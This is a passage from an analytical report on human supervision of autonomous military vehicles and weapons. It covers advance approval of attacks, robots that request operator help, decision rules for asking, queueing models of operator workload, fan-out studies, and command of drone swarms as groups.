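The operator also loses some of the understanding that made her judgement useful. She has not followed the truck for the past hour, and may see only the pictures that the software has selected. The NATO group therefore wanted displays that let operators assess the situation independently of the computer's recommendation. Doing this properly may take her more than five minutes for each remaining decision. Evidence on whether she would notice a bad recommendation comes from the experiments on consent and veto, and from the record of the Patriot missile batteries that shot down friendly aircraft in 2003.

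### Approving in advance within limits

A person can also judge the attack before launch and limit its area, time and types of target. The weapon then acts alone within those limits. The NATO group proposed similar "contracts" between an operator and a computer, which would restrict what the computer could do and leave the operator in overall control. If one ten-minute judgement covers six vehicles for an hour, it replaces an hour of separate decisions. The weapon can also react at its own speed and continue without a link to the operator.

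The drawback is that the person decides before seeing the situation in which the weapon will strike. Just Security gives the example of a brigade that launches a swarm of drones at a formation of tanks that a reconnaissance aircraft spotted twenty minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered for cover. It is unclear whether the drones may now hunt for single tanks that seem to belong to the formation, and whether the commander who approved the attack is responsible if the drones break the law of war in doing so.

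Tighter limits would help, but they make the weapon less useful. A tank that drives at 30 kilometres an hour can be 10 kilometres away in any direction after twenty minutes, so the search area is a circle of about 314 square kilometres. If a commander approves only the original spot, there will often be no attack at all, but approving the whole circle includes everyone else in it. The target type raises the same difficulty. "This formation" may no longer exist when the drones arrive, but "any armoured vehicle" could include vehicles the commander never considered.

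Draper and colleagues conclude their report by leaving the final decision to engage a target to a person, but in the introduction they imagine a swarm that waits over enemy territory and destroys any missile batteries it finds. These positions are consistent only if giving the swarm its orders counts as the human decision.

Approving an attack in advance gives up the least human judgment when the target is distinctive, the area is nearly empty and the attack follows soon after. The Israeli Harpy, which has attacked enemy radars since the early 1990s, comes close to meeting these conditions because it searches for radar signals. Advance approval gives up the most judgment among civilians, where the situation can change before the attack. The directive requires the weapon to stop or ask its operator if that happens, but this works only if the weapon can recognise the change.

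## The case for robots that ask for help

A weapon can stop or ask its operator when the situation changes only if it notices the change. Early research on help requests dealt with a more ordinary case, a robot that has found something in its path but cannot identify it. In *Collaboration, Dialogue, and Human-Robot Interaction*, Fong, Thorpe and Baur describe a robot driving outdoors that comes to tall grass and cannot tell from its sensors whether the grass is dangerous. Their *Robot as Partner* explains that a robot that cannot ask for help has only poor options. It can wait for the path to clear, which may never happen, look for a way round, which may use too much time and power, or drive on and risk damage. A robot that can ask for help sends a camera picture to a person, who may see at once that it is only grass.

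People who favour robots that ask for help argue that people and machines are good at different things. Robots plan well when a problem has clear rules, but Fong and colleagues thought them poor at recognising objects and judging unfamiliar situations. They conclude that a robot should work alone and ask for help when a person would do better. Software recognises objects far better now than in the early 2000s, so robots need help with fewer things, but the argument holds as long as people remain better at some tasks.

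Barnes, Chen and Hill (2017), in *Humans and Autonomy*, make the military version of the argument for the US Army Research Laboratory. A person knows more about politics and changing objectives, while software may have a precise method for solving a technical problem. The software might detect an object and let a person judge its significance. It should avoid a collision without waiting for permission, but the person should be able to take back control in an emergency, for example to stop an attack on friendly troops.

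Bryan Clark, an analyst at the Washington think tank the Hudson Institute, calls the range between full autonomy and remote control the "messy middle". In Seapower's *Analyst*, a report on a defence industry conference, he says 90% of the Pentagon's missions fall there, but doesn't explain how he got that figure. He says few unmanned vehicles work this way because planners can't tell in advance how much help a mission will need. The Navy had expected some unmanned boats to run alone for months, but they needed people to repair and refuel them after about a week.

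### Collaborative control

Fong, Thorpe and Baur (1999) proposed in *Collaborative Control* that a robot should treat its operator as "an imprecise, limited source of information", much like a noisy sensor. In their system, called collaborative control, the robot detects when it is in trouble and sends the operator a question, whereas in supervisory control the operator has to notice the trouble.

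A robot that asks for help needs some ability to judge its own limits. It also has to keep itself safe without help, because the operator may be busy or give a wrong answer.

The prototype had ten questions about driving and safety. Each question had two scores from 0 to 100, one for the accuracy and one for the expertise needed to give a useful answer. The researchers also wrote three user profiles. The novice scored 30 on both, the scientist scored 50 for accuracy and 100 for expertise, and the expert scored 100 on both. The last column of the table treats each question's scores as minimums for the user's scores.

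| Question | Accuracy | Expertise | Who qualifies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can I drive through? (with a picture) | 50 | 50 | Scientist, expert |
| Is this a rock? (with a picture) | 0 | 50 | Scientist, expert |
| Stopped due to collision danger. Disable safeguards? | 100 | 0 | Expert |
| My motors are stalled. Can you come over and help? | 0 | 0 | Anyone |

The robot worked with one user at a time, so it chose questions to suit that person. A unit with several operators could instead use the same scores to send each question to someone who can answer it. Fong and colleagues set all the scores by hand and admitted that good values were hard to find.

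A program called the query manager collected the waiting questions and threw away any that had expired. When the user was ready to answer, it presented the most urgent one. With two robots, it ranked the questions from both in a single queue.

The robot could not count on an answer. Fong's doctoral thesis, *Collaborative Control* (2001), stressed that the system did not need the person to respond by a critical moment. If nobody answered, the robot could try to solve the problem itself, and the system could give it more autonomy. *Multi-Robot Remote Driving With Collaborative Control* (Fong, Thorpe and Baur, 2003) describes an indoor test in which one operator used two robots to watch for intruders. A robot that detected motion sent a picture, asked whether it showed an intruder and offered to follow him. The paper suggested that if no answer came, the robot might sensibly follow him until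 someone told it to stop. A robot with stalled motors, however, had to stay where it was, and some safeguards kept a robot from moving until the user replied.

The tests showed that a short answer from the operator could get a stopped robot moving again. In an office, the researchers put a cardboard cat in front of a robot. Its sonar detected an obstacle, so it stopped, sent a picture and asked whether it could drive through. The operator said yes and it drove on. Two of the eight people in a later study used this question deliberately. They steered the robot at a narrow opening, waited for it to ask and answered yes. The other six did not discover this method and could not get the robot through tight passages.

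These were small demonstrations, and the researchers did not compare the robots' performance with ordinary remote control. They also warned that a system whose division of work keeps changing is harder to test, because engineers may be unable to reproduce the situation in which it failed. That is a serious drawback for a military that must test its weapons in realistic conditions before using them.

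### Coactive design

In collaborative control, a robot looks for help after it runs into a problem. In *Coactive Design*, Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2014) wanted designers to plan for help from the start. They hoped to make robots less like remote-controlled tools or independent machines and more like teammates who depend on one another. In their method, the designer breaks a mission into small tasks, lists the abilities each task requires, and works out who could do the work and who could assist for each ability.

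Zach (2016), in *Unmanned Tactical Autonomous Control and Collaboration Coactive Design*, applied the method to an experimental Marine Corps team of people, drones and ground robots known as UTACC. Zach was a Marine captain, and he wrote the study as a master's thesis for the Marine Corps Warfighting Laboratory. He rated every member of the team on each ability with a colour code adapted from Johnson's:

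| Colour | Member who does the task | Member who might help |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Can do it all | Could make the work more efficient |
| Yellow | Can do it all, but not with full reliability | Could make it more reliable |
| Orange | Can contribute but needs help | Has to help |
| Red | Cannot do it | Cannot help |

Suppose a robot has to search a room for an object. It can usually do this alone, but it cannot see the top of a tall table. The robot gets a yellow rating, and so does a person who could check the table for it. The designer can use these ratings to decide where the robot needs a way to ask for help. A robot rated orange always needs help, while one rated yellow needs it only sometimes. If a robot is unreliable and everyone else is rated red, it has nobody to ask, so if it fails, the mission fails too.

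Before a reconnaissance mission, for example, a drone maps the ground between the team and its objective. Zach thought the drone could find a safe path through the airspace by itself, but a Marine had to choose the area to map. He advised engineers to improve the exchange of information rather than automate that choice, because a Marine can make it quickly and would rather keep control of it. Moving the edge of the area a few millimetres on a tablet might add three hours, two more passes and a fuel stop to the drone's flight. The display should therefore show the new flight time while the Marine is still drawing.

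Zach similarly advised engineers not to build elaborate software for recognizing threats if the robot could alert a Marine, who would quickly confirm or dismiss the threat. Johnson's team had saved time and money this way when preparing for the 2015 DARPA Robotics Challenge, where it came second of 24 teams with the same score as the winner. But the team had only one robot. A Marine who receives alerts from six machines may not have time to check them all, and better recognition software would then be worth paying for.

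Zach also used Johnson's three requirements for teamwork:

- **Observability** means that team members can see each other's relevant status and what each knows about the task.
- **Predictability** means that they can rely on one another's actions when they plan their own.
- **Directability** means that they can influence one another, whether by an order, a warning or a request for help.

Fong's system already met part of the last requirement. Zach objected that the person handed the robot simple tasks, much as in remote control, and that the system did not cover work the person and robot do together.

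The study is a design analysis, and its colours reflect one infantry officer's judgement. Zach also reduced the team to one drone, one ground robot and one human element to keep the tables manageable. The laboratory tried out the UTACC robots at Quantico in April 2016. Brady (2016) called these tests "conceptual" in *Marine Corps Warfighting Lab tests autonomous reconnaissance*. *Unmanned Tactical Autonomous Control and Collaboration (UTAC) immediate actions* (Wilcox and Chenoweth, 2017) extended the analysis to a drill for a four-person Marine fire team. An article from the Marine Corps Association urged the whole Corps to aim for interdependence instead of autonomy.

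### Information, a decision or a takeover

A robot that asks "Is this a rock?" needs information, and can decide what to do once it has the answer. A robot that asks "Can I drive through?" needs a decision, so a person chooses the action and the robot carries it out. A robot with stalled motors needs a takeover, in which a person does the work, either remotely or at the machine.

A question can combine two of these. The robot that had detected motion asked for information about a picture, but it also announced that it would follow the man if the answer was yes. This warned the operator of the consequence, but if she looked only at the picture, she might identify the man correctly and start a pursuit she did not want.

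A takeover usually uses the most operator time, because the operator first has to work out what has happened to the robot. Zach suggested having one Marine drive by remote control while another answers all the alerts.

The type of request also affects what the robot can do if nobody answers. If it asked for information, it can fall back on its own estimate. If it asked for a takeover, it may only be able to make itself safe and wait. If it asked for a decision, its response depends on whether the designer made it wait for the operator's consent or let it act unless the operator vetoes the action. Barnes and colleagues describe a missile defence in which the operator can intervene until a time limit, after which the system fires automatically. If a drone asks whether to attack a truck, someone who wants a human decision before each attack would insist that the drone not attack without an answer.

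### A rule for asking

A robot that never asks for help will sometimes get stuck or break something, but asking about everything takes as much of the operator's attention as remote control. A short calculation shows which questions are worth asking. Suppose the robot succeeds with probability p alone and q with help, and success is worth V more than failure. An answer arrives in time with probability a, and otherwise the robot proceeds alone. Let k be the loss from taking the operator's attention and w the loss from waiting, both in the same units as V.

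If the robot proceeds alone from the start, the expected value is pV. If it asks, the expected value is

a × q × V + (1 − a) × p × V − k − w

The difference between the two is a(q − p)V − k − w, so the robot should ask when

a(q − p)V > k + w

Suppose the robot in the tall grass has a 0.6 chance of getting through alone and a 0.9 chance with help. Success is worth 100, the chance of an answer in time is 0.8, and the penalty for using the operator's attention is 5. Before penalties, the expected gain from asking is 0.8 × 0.3 × 100 = 24. If the penalty for waiting is 10, the penalties total 15 and the robot should ask. If the penalty for waiting is 20, perhaps because a convoy is stopped behind the robot, they total 25 and it should go on alone. The second case is close, since asking has an expected value of 59 and going alone has 60.

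A designer might prefer a simpler rule, such as asking whenever the robot's confidence falls below 0.7. The table compares this rule with the calculation, keeping a at 0.8 and k at 5.

| Case | p | q | V | w | Gain | Cost | Calculation | Fixed threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short wait | 0.6 | 0.9 | 100 | 10 | 24 | 15 | Ask | Ask |
| Long wait | 0.6 | 0.9 | 100 | 20 | 24 | 25 | Go alone | Ask |
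| Picture too poor for anyone to judge | 0.3 | 0.35 | 100 | 10 | 4 | 15 | Go alone | Ask |
| Very valuable cargo | 0.9 | 0.99 | 1,000 | 10 | 72 | 15 | Ask | Go alone |

The fixed threshold gives the wrong answer in three of the four cases because it depends only on p, and not on whether the operator can do better, how bad a failure would be or how long the robot has to wait. The correct threshold is q − (k + w) / (aV), which is about 0.71 for the short wait and 0.59 for the long one.

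Whether the robot should ask also depends on the type of request. If the robot in the first case needed a takeover with an attention penalty of 20 instead of 5, the total penalty would be 30 and the robot should try alone.

Collaborative control used rough substitutes for some of these numbers. One score rated the user's accuracy, which helped indicate q, and another rated how often he could answer, which affects a. Priorities and expiry times reflected the stakes and the urgency. The hardest number to estimate is probably p, since a robot that misjudges the grass may also misjudge its chance of getting through it. The value of k changes from minute to minute, because an operator who answers one robot is neglecting the others.

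The rule treats asking as a single choice, but a robot may have several steps available. In *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World*, Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe (2011) study machines that vary how much they decide alone. They call the question of when to transfer decisions between machines and people "arguably the fundamental research problem" in the field. Their method plans a sequence of steps in which a machine can pass a decision to a person, take it back, or change its arrangements with teammates so that a delay does less harm. It uses a mathematical model, the Markov decision process, to select the best sequence when the outcomes are uncertain. They used this method in a software system that helped a research group with its daily work. The robot in the grass might ask for help, tell the convoy to take another road, and then drive on alone if it still had no answer.

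Someone who wants a person to decide on every attack would still object, because under the rule an armed drone would attack without approval whenever the drawbacks of asking were too great. The rule suits choices that the commander is willing to leave to the robot, such as how to get past an obstacle.

### Do requests save the operator any work?

Critics can object that when a robot asks for help, it only moves the work back to the operator. The best evidence for this objection comes from Fong, Thorpe and Baur, who invented collaborative control. For *Robot, asker of questions* (2003), they watched eight volunteers drive a robot around a cluttered laboratory for about an hour each. The researchers triggered some of the robot's questions themselves, for example by simulating a rise in temperature.

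One volunteer got three questions in quick succession while he was trying to drive through a narrow passage. He said he was tired of answering and ignored the robot until it would no longer move. Others put off answering for long periods because they had to stop driving to reply. Some missed questions, and a few noticed only that a light had stopped blinking.

Tired users also gave worse answers. When the robot stopped and asked for a new temperature limit, two people set it as high as they could, which weakened the safeguard that had made the robot stop. One of them explained, "I'll set it really high so I won't be bothered again."

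Fong and colleagues concluded that human help is a limited resource. Better engineering could make the robot's questions somewhat less annoying. For instance, the robot kept repeating a question about low power because its battery voltage rose and fell as it turned, and a program that remembered the last answer could have prevented this. Novice volunteers said the questions helped them understand the robot's problems. Experts said the questions kept them involved, although they tired of them sooner than the novices did.

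Defenders of help requests, such as Fong and colleagues in *Robot as Partner*, argue that an operator no longer has to monitor every robot at once if each can call for attention. Suppose she would otherwise watch each of six robots for ten seconds of every minute, which would take all her time. If each robot instead asks three questions an hour and each answer takes a minute, she spends only eighteen minutes an hour answering. If each asks ten questions an hour, answering takes as long as watching would have.

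The study of eight volunteers cannot show how often real robots would reach that point. Each person drove a single robot most of the time, so requests for help could not have saved much monitoring. Fong and colleagues doubted that one person could help a large number of robots individually, and suggested that the robots travel in formation so that the operator could deal with them as a group.

The reply also depends on the robot asking when something is wrong. One volunteer never questioned the robot about its status because, he said, "I expected that anything important would be asked by the robot." The saving comes from an operator being able to rely on this and stop watching. But if the robot mistakes a ditch for a road, it will not detect a problem or ask for help, and she will miss the mistake because she is not watching.

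## How many vehicles one person can supervise

Even if an operator spends only eighteen minutes an hour answering six robots, two may need her in the same minute, and one of them then has to wait. Fan-out does not account for these waits. Nehme and Cummings (2007), in *An Analysis of Heterogeneity in Futuristic Unmanned Vehicle Systems*, list the assumptions behind it: vehicles ask for attention one at a time and get it immediately, the operator is never idle while a vehicle needs her, and she always turns to the vehicle that needs her. People cannot keep this up, so the practical number of vehicles is lower than the fan-out.

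### Waiting for a busy operator

An example with invented figures shows how much lower. Suppose each vehicle runs alone for ten minutes on average, then stops and needs two minutes of the operator's attention before it can go on. The fan-out is then 10 / 2 = 5. (Some researchers also count the vehicle the operator is dealing with, which gives 6.) If every vehicle kept exactly to these times, the operator could stagger six of them so that five were always working while she dealt with the sixth, and none would have to wait for her.

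Real vehicles are less regular. Suppose both times follow an exponential distribution, so a vehicle that has run for twenty minutes is no more likely to stop in the next minute than one that has just started. Assume also that the vehicles are identical and independent, and that the operator notices every stop immediately, deals with the vehicles one at a time in the order they stopped, and loses no time switching between them.

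Let N be the number of vehicles and P(n) the share of the time in which n of them are not working. When n − 1 vehicles have stopped, N − n + 1 are still running, and each stops on average once every ten minutes. The operator gets one vehicle going again every two minutes. In the long run the number of stopped vehicles must rise from n − 1 to n as often as it falls from n to n − 1, so

P(n) × 1/2 = P(n − 1) × (N − n + 1) / 10

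which gives

P(n) = 0.2 × (N − n + 1) × P(n − 1)

For six vehicles, we can provisionally set P(0) to 1. Then P(1) is 0.2 × 6 × 1 = 1.2, P(2) is 0.2 × 5 × 1.2 = 1.2, and the remaining values are 0.96, 0.576, 0.230 and 0.046. All seven values add up to 5.212. Dividing each by this total gives the shares of time, so all six vehicles are running 1 / 5.212, or 19%, of the time.

The operator is therefore busy the other 81% of the time, so she restarts 0.81 / 2 = 0.404 vehicles a minute. Each running vehicle stops 0.1 times a minute, so an average of 4.04 must be running to keep her that busy. Of the other 1.96 vehicles, 0.81 are with the operator and 1.15 are waiting. The same steps give the other rows of the table.

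| Vehicles | Working | With the operator | Waiting | Average wait | Operator busy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.0 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.3 min | 60% |
| 5 | 3.6 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 2.0 min | 72% |
| 6 | 4.0 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 2.8 min | 81% |
| 8 | 4.6 | 0.9 | 2.4 | 5.2 min | 93% |
| 12 | 5.0 | 1.0 | 6.0 | 12.1 min | 99.7% |

Doubling the fleet from six vehicles to twelve adds less than one working vehicle and leaves half the fleet waiting at any moment. The average wait more than quadruples. If the times varied less than in the example, a fleet of six would keep more vehicles working, between 4.0 and 5.0.

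The operator may also become overloaded before the fleet reaches its limit. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, cite several studies in which people performed significantly worse once they were busy more than 70% of the time. In the example, an operator passes 70% with five vehicles.

How much a wait matters depends on the vehicle. An aircraft that circles for three minutes loses some film and fuel, but an underwater vehicle that has to surface to communicate may be in danger for as long as it waits.

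### Waiting to be noticed

The example assumed that the operator notices every stop at once. Cummings and Mitchell wanted to include the time when a vehicle needs attention and the operator doesn't know it. They used the version of fan-out that counts the vehicle with the operator, and added two waiting times to it:

FO = NT / (IT + WTQ + WTSA) + 1

NT is the neglect time and IT is the interaction time. WTQ is the time a vehicle waits in the queue while the operator deals with others, and WTSA is the time it waits because the operator has lost track of the situation and hasn't noticed the problem. With a neglect time of ten minutes and an interaction time of two, the formula gives 6 vehicles if there is no waiting. If the average vehicle also waits one minute in the queue and two minutes for the operator to notice it, the formula gives 3.

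They measured these waits in an experiment with twelve people, nine of whom had flown aircraft. Each person supervised four simulated aircraft on a mission to attack air defences. The aircraft flew themselves, and the operator changed their routes and targets when something unexpected happened. There were two half-hour sessions, one with seven such changes and one with thirteen.

Each person used one of four versions of the planning software. The simplest showed the schedule as a table of text, and another drew it as a timeline. A third version added warnings of busy periods ahead and suggested how to avoid them. With the most automated version, the aircraft armed and fired their weapons unless the operator stopped them within 30 seconds. In the other three, the operator had to give those commands.

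Unnoticed problems caused 63% of the waiting in the easier session and 72% in the harder one. These waits averaged 264 seconds, compared with 35 seconds for waits in the queue. Some people forgot to fire at a target and left the aircraft circling over it. Others let an aircraft fly into a dangerous area without trying to turn it round.

Including waiting times lowered the predicted number of aircraft per operator by 36% with the most automated software and by as much as 67% with the other versions. People who received warnings and suggestions did worst in the harder session. The advice was meant to save their attention, but they kept trying to perfect the schedule for later in the mission and missed what the aircraft needed at the time.

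With only three people per version, the differences between versions are uncertain. The software also counted a problem as unnoticed whenever the operator was doing nothing while a vehicle needed help, even if the operator had seen the problem and was working out a solution.

Another weakness of the formula is that the waits depend on how many vehicles the operator already has. For the queue in the table, it gives 4.0 vehicles with waits from a fleet of four, 3.1 with waits from a fleet of six and 1.7 with waits from a fleet of twelve, even though the fleet of twelve has the most vehicles working. Cummings and Mitchell present the result as an upper limit rather than an exact prediction, but even as a limit it is meaningful only if the waits were measured in a fleet of about the size in question.

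### Switching and mixed fleets

An operator who turns from one aircraft to another has to remember where the new one is and what it was doing. Cummings and Mitchell could not separate the time this takes from the rest of the interaction, because their software recorded when someone selected an aircraft but not when that person understood its situation. In the queue example, an extra half minute per switch would reduce fan-out from 5 to 4. With six vehicles, the number working would drop from 4.0 to 3.5 and the average wait would rise from 2.8 to 4.5 minutes.

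In *A Predictive Model for Human-Unmanned Vehicle Systems*, Crandall, Cummings and Nehme include switching between vehicles in their model without knowing exactly what it involves. They start from a log that records, moment by moment, the state of each vehicle and which one the operator is dealing with. From the log they estimate how a vehicle behaves with and without the operator's attention, how long the operator takes between vehicles, and which vehicle the operator picks next. They then simulate new missions by drawing from these observations.

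This method keeps information that average neglect and interaction times lose, such as an operator's tendency to choose the wrong vehicle. Crandall and colleagues report that it accurately described people supervising a simulated search and rescue, and could predict the effects of changing the display or the vehicles' automation. But the time between vehicles in their log includes any time the operator spent watching the fleet, which may be useful work. They also assumed that all the vehicles were the same type.

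Switching between vehicles is probably harder in a mixed fleet. Nehme and Cummings simulated an operator with three vehicles that each needed ten seconds of attention at a time. An aircraft taking pictures could run alone for 60 seconds on average, a boat for 30, and an aircraft relaying radio messages for 120.

Replacing one of three picture-taking aircraft with a boat increased the operator's workload and worsened mission performance. Replacing it with a relay aircraft instead reduced her workload. The relay aircraft improved performance when she kept intervening before vehicles needed her, but made no significant difference when she waited until they did. A mixed fleet can therefore be easier to supervise than a uniform one if the new vehicle needs little attention.

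The simulated operator did worse with one vehicle of each kind than with three identical aircraft. While running, the boat in the mixed fleet needs attention twice a minute, the picture-taking aircraft once a minute and the relay aircraft once every two minutes. That adds up to 3.5 times a minute, against three for the identical aircraft, so the operator would have been busier even if switching took no time. Nehme and Cummings attributed the worse performance to switching between vehicles because they thought the average neglect time was 60 seconds in both fleets. The average for the mixed fleet is actually 70 seconds, and it is misleading because a fleet with a longer average can still need attention more often.

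No people took part in the simulation, and some of its results follow from the researchers' assumptions. For example, they assumed that an operator keeps track of the situation best when she is busy half the time, so a much busier operator was bound to do worse. *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control*, the 2007 survey, found no experiments on mixed fleets of unmanned vehicles. It suggested that the variety of an operator's tasks may limit her more than the number of vehicles does.

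### The laboratory estimates

The survey also collected the largest number of vehicles one person could control in each of several studies. All the studies used simulators, and most date from 2002 to 2007.

| Vehicles and task | Published | What the automation did | Number | Basis of the number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small aircraft, with navigation and camera work | 2005 | Helped with flying or sounded alerts | 2 | A projection, if the automation is reliable |
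| Several aircraft supervised together | 2002 and 2004 | Proposed actions for approval or veto | 4 | The most aircraft that the volunteers had |
| Combat aircraft | 2006 | Proposed targets and routes for approval | 4 | A limit set by the designers after tests with 4, 6 and 8 |
| Combat aircraft attacking air defences | 2007 | Followed planned routes and helped with the schedule | 5 | A prediction from a model |
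| Munitions that search for targets | 2006 | Found targets and divided the work among themselves | 8 | The researchers' estimate |
| Tomahawk missiles that can change target in flight | 2007 | Did everything except assign targets | 12 | An experiment |

In the study in the first row, Stephen Dixon, Christopher Wickens and D. Chang found that one person could manage only one aircraft without the extra automation. They thought reliable automation might allow two, but performance still fell as the workload rose, even when the automation made no mistakes. In the studies in the second row, Heath Ruff and colleagues found that volunteers trusted unreliable automation less as the number of aircraft grew.

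Cummings and colleagues saw a trend in these figures. People managed four or five vehicles when software helped with navigation and a person approved its proposals, and eight to twelve when software made more of the decisions. Automation is a plausible explanation for the increase, but the tasks changed too. The munitions and missiles fly fast and don't return, so the operator has little time or fuel to do anything except choose targets. An aircraft that has to film a road and come home demands more of the operator, and better automation would not change what the aircraft has to do.

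The numbers also measure different things. Ruff's studies could not have found a limit above four, because nobody in them had more than four aircraft. The figure of five is partly extrapolated from Cummings and Mitchell's work, in which everyone supervised four. The figure of eight depends on munitions that can coordinate an attack by themselves, which no military had in service at the time. The figure of twelve is the number of missiles people controlled in an experiment.

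The studies also lacked a common standard of success. In most of them, an expert watched and judged whether the operator's performance was acceptable. Cummings and colleagues assigned the levels of automation afterwards, from studies that were not designed for the comparison, and called the levels approximate. Putting 2, 4, 5, 8 and 12 on one scale would therefore suggest a progression that nobody has measured.

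Even for a single task, the largest manageable number may not be the best one. The model behind the figure of five added up penalties for a mission, including those for fuel use, missed targets and delays caused by the operator. Missions with too few aircraft missed targets, while in those with too many, the penalties for running the aircraft and keeping them waiting outweighed the benefit of hitting more targets. Two to four aircraft worked best, although performance did not become much worse until about five.

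### Perkins's revised model

Olsen and Wood noticed in their maze tests that people often redirected a robot before it got stuck. Perkins, Johnson and colleagues (2025) return to this problem in *Fan-Out Revisited* and argue that neglect time mixes up how long the robot can work by itself with how long the operator thinks it can. The robot's ability sets an upper limit on fan-out, and the fan-out people achieve falls further below that limit as the operator's estimate gets worse.

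Suppose a robot can work for ten minutes and each interaction takes two. If the operator always returns after six minutes, each interaction produces only six minutes of work, so fan-out falls from 5 to 3. If she overestimates how long the robot can work and returns after fifteen minutes, it sits idle for five. With six robots on that schedule, an average of about 3.5 would be working, even if none had to wait while she helped another.

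*A Human Multi-Agent Teaming Testbed* (Perkins, Sevil and Johnson, 2025) describes a computer game, based on an escape room, that was built to measure both quantities. The player sends robots to collect keys and open a series of locks before time runs out. She cannot watch all the robots continuously. In the first version, when she gives a robot an order, she estimates how long it will work, and the game shows her a countdown based on her estimate. The game records how long each robot could have worked and how many robots are active each second.

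The second version is less predictable. Robots can carry out a list of tasks, but walls and moving traffic may block their way, and in some trials they send messages about problems. If a player interrupts a robot, the game estimates how long it could have worked without interruption by adding the time it had already worked to the time it would have needed to finish its planned path. Heavy traffic can make this estimate wrong.

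In *Fan-Out Revisited*, the new model predicted the number of active robots better than the two most common older models, which both overestimated it. *Investigating the Role of Uncertainty in Scalability of Human Multi-Robot Teams* (2025) confirmed the improvement in a new test with more uncertainty. Perkins (2025) reports the same result across three experiments in *A Predictive Model for Understanding and Enhancing Scalability of Human-Multi-Agent Teams*. He concludes that the match between the robots' ability and the way the operator divides her attention determines how many robots she can use, and that more autonomy alone is not enough.

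This evidence is better than the evidence for the formula with waiting times, because the researchers compared predictions with the fan-out people achieved. But in their game, they counted any robot that was doing something as active, so a robot carrying the wrong key to the wrong door counted as much as one about to open the last lock. The model could therefore predict fan-out well without predicting how well the mission will go. The people who developed the model have also done most of the testing.

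Both versions of the game are open source, so outside groups could repeat the work. Only three of the 17 earlier simulations that Perkins and his co-authors reviewed appeared to be available to other researchers. The 17 simulations also differed in what the person had to do. Some people planned the whole mission, some handed out tasks from an existing plan, and others only helped robots that were stuck. Someone who only helps stuck robots can probably supervise more of them than someone who also has to work out the plan.

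### Sharing a fleet between operators

All these models have one operator, but military operators work in teams. Whetten, Goodrich and Guo, in *Beyond Robot Fan-Out*, asked 48 novices to search a simulated site for explosives, 16 of them alone and 32 in pairs. Half the groups had six robots that looked for bombs in buildings. The other half had the same six plus eight more that swept the ground outside for mines. Partners could each give orders to any robot and talk through a chat window.

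People working in pairs kept over 35% fewer robots active per person than people working alone. With only the bomb robots, the average per person fell from 3.47 to 2.19. Some of that drop was unavoidable, because a pair had the same six robots as a single operator and could not have averaged more than three active robots each.

The second person also added little to the main task. Pairs found about 7 bombs and 30 mines, compared with 5 and 28 for one person. The researchers attribute this partly to the site, which had only five buildings to search. Most mines lay near the entrances, so the remaining ones became harder to find. A second operator might have been more useful in a larger area.

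The pairs did have more attention to spare. With both kinds of robot, each partner answered 42% more questions from a simulated commander than someone working alone, and reported less time pressure. Pairs also found more mines when one partner took charge of most of the mine robots. The correlation was very strong (0.89), but it comes from only eight pairs. Dividing the bomb robots unevenly made no difference.

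Whetten and colleagues then studied this spare capacity in a simulation and concluded that teams may do better when their operators are not working at full capacity. The queue example also supports this. An operator who is busy 60% of the time can usually start on a new problem soon, but if she is busy 93% of the time, a new problem waits more than five minutes on average. Giving her enough vehicles to use up all her idle time raises fan-out, but it removes the time she would need in an emergency.

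Pooling operators can make better use of their spare time. Suppose two people supervise twelve vehicles with the same times as before. If each supervises six, about 8.1 vehicles are working and the average wait is 2.8 minutes. If either person can help any vehicle, about 8.6 are working and the average wait falls to 2.0 minutes, because no vehicle waits for one operator while the other is free. This supports Sibley and colleagues' proposal to pool operators.

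However, an operator from a pool often has to take over a vehicle that somebody else was handling. If this adds half a minute to each interaction, only about 7.5 of the twelve vehicles are working, fewer than with separate fleets. To benefit from pooling, operators therefore need a display that lets them understand an unfamiliar vehicle quickly.

### Commanding a swarm as one unit

An operator can avoid much of this queueing by giving one order to many vehicles. If she sends fifty drones to search a valley and they divide the area among themselves, the fifty take up a single place in her queue. In the earlier example, six such groups would keep her as busy as six separate vehicles. Her span of control would be 300 drones, with about four groups, or 200 drones, working at any time.

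The time-based models leave out a limit on how many separate things a person can keep track of at once. *Improving Human Performance Using Mixed Granularity of Control in Multi-Human Multi-Robot Interaction* (2019) puts this limit at about seven, give or take two. An operator can supervise a large swarm within that limit only by seeing the swarm as a few groups.

Whether an operator can treat a swarm as one unit depends on how the swarm handles failures. *A Framework for Safely Scaling Multi-Agent Teams*, an article in the Australian Army Journal, discusses drones that each map part of a large area. If one is lost and the others redistribute its work themselves, the operator can go on treating the swarm as a single unit. Otherwise, the map has a gap and somebody has to reassign the work.

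The drones' individual problems put a new limit on the size of the swarm. Suppose each drone has a problem once every five hours, and the operator needs two minutes to solve it. With 150 drones, she has thirty problems an hour, which take the full hour to solve. She could supervise more than 150 only if the drones solved some problems themselves, or if they were cheap enough that she could ignore the ones in trouble.

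In Perkins's experiments, players had to command robots in groups to control large numbers of them, but they could then see less of what individual robots were doing and had less influence over them. That may be acceptable when every drone has the same simple job, but it is a serious loss if one has found a target or is heading towards a friendly unit. Anyone who claims that one person can supervise 300 drones should therefore also state how many groups the drones form and whether the operator can still inspect and redirect a single drone.

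### Measuring the limit for one system

Designers would need to test several fleet sizes on the same mission to find the right number for a particular system, with the operators and displays they intend to use. The largest fleet should be clearly too big, since otherwise the test may not reach the operators' limit. The main measure should be mission results, such as targets found, targets missed and vehicles lost. If eight aircraft find no more targets than six, the extra two are wasted even if they keep flying.

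Researchers should also record when each vehicle first needs attention, when the operator notices, when she starts and finishes dealing with it, and when the vehicle resumes useful work. These times show whether she is overloaded or isn't noticing problems. More automation may help if she is overloaded, but she may need a better display if she is missing problems. Researchers can record when she notices by asking her to press a key as soon as she sees a problem, though this may make her more watchful than usual.

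Some problems must come without an alarm, because problems that operators didn't notice caused most of the waiting in Cummings and Mitchell's experiment. Some sessions should also last as long as a real shift. Cummings and Mitchell point out that people lose track when bored as well as when busy, and a half-hour session is too short to show much boredom. A model built from the logs can help identify other fleet sizes to try, but someone still has to test them.

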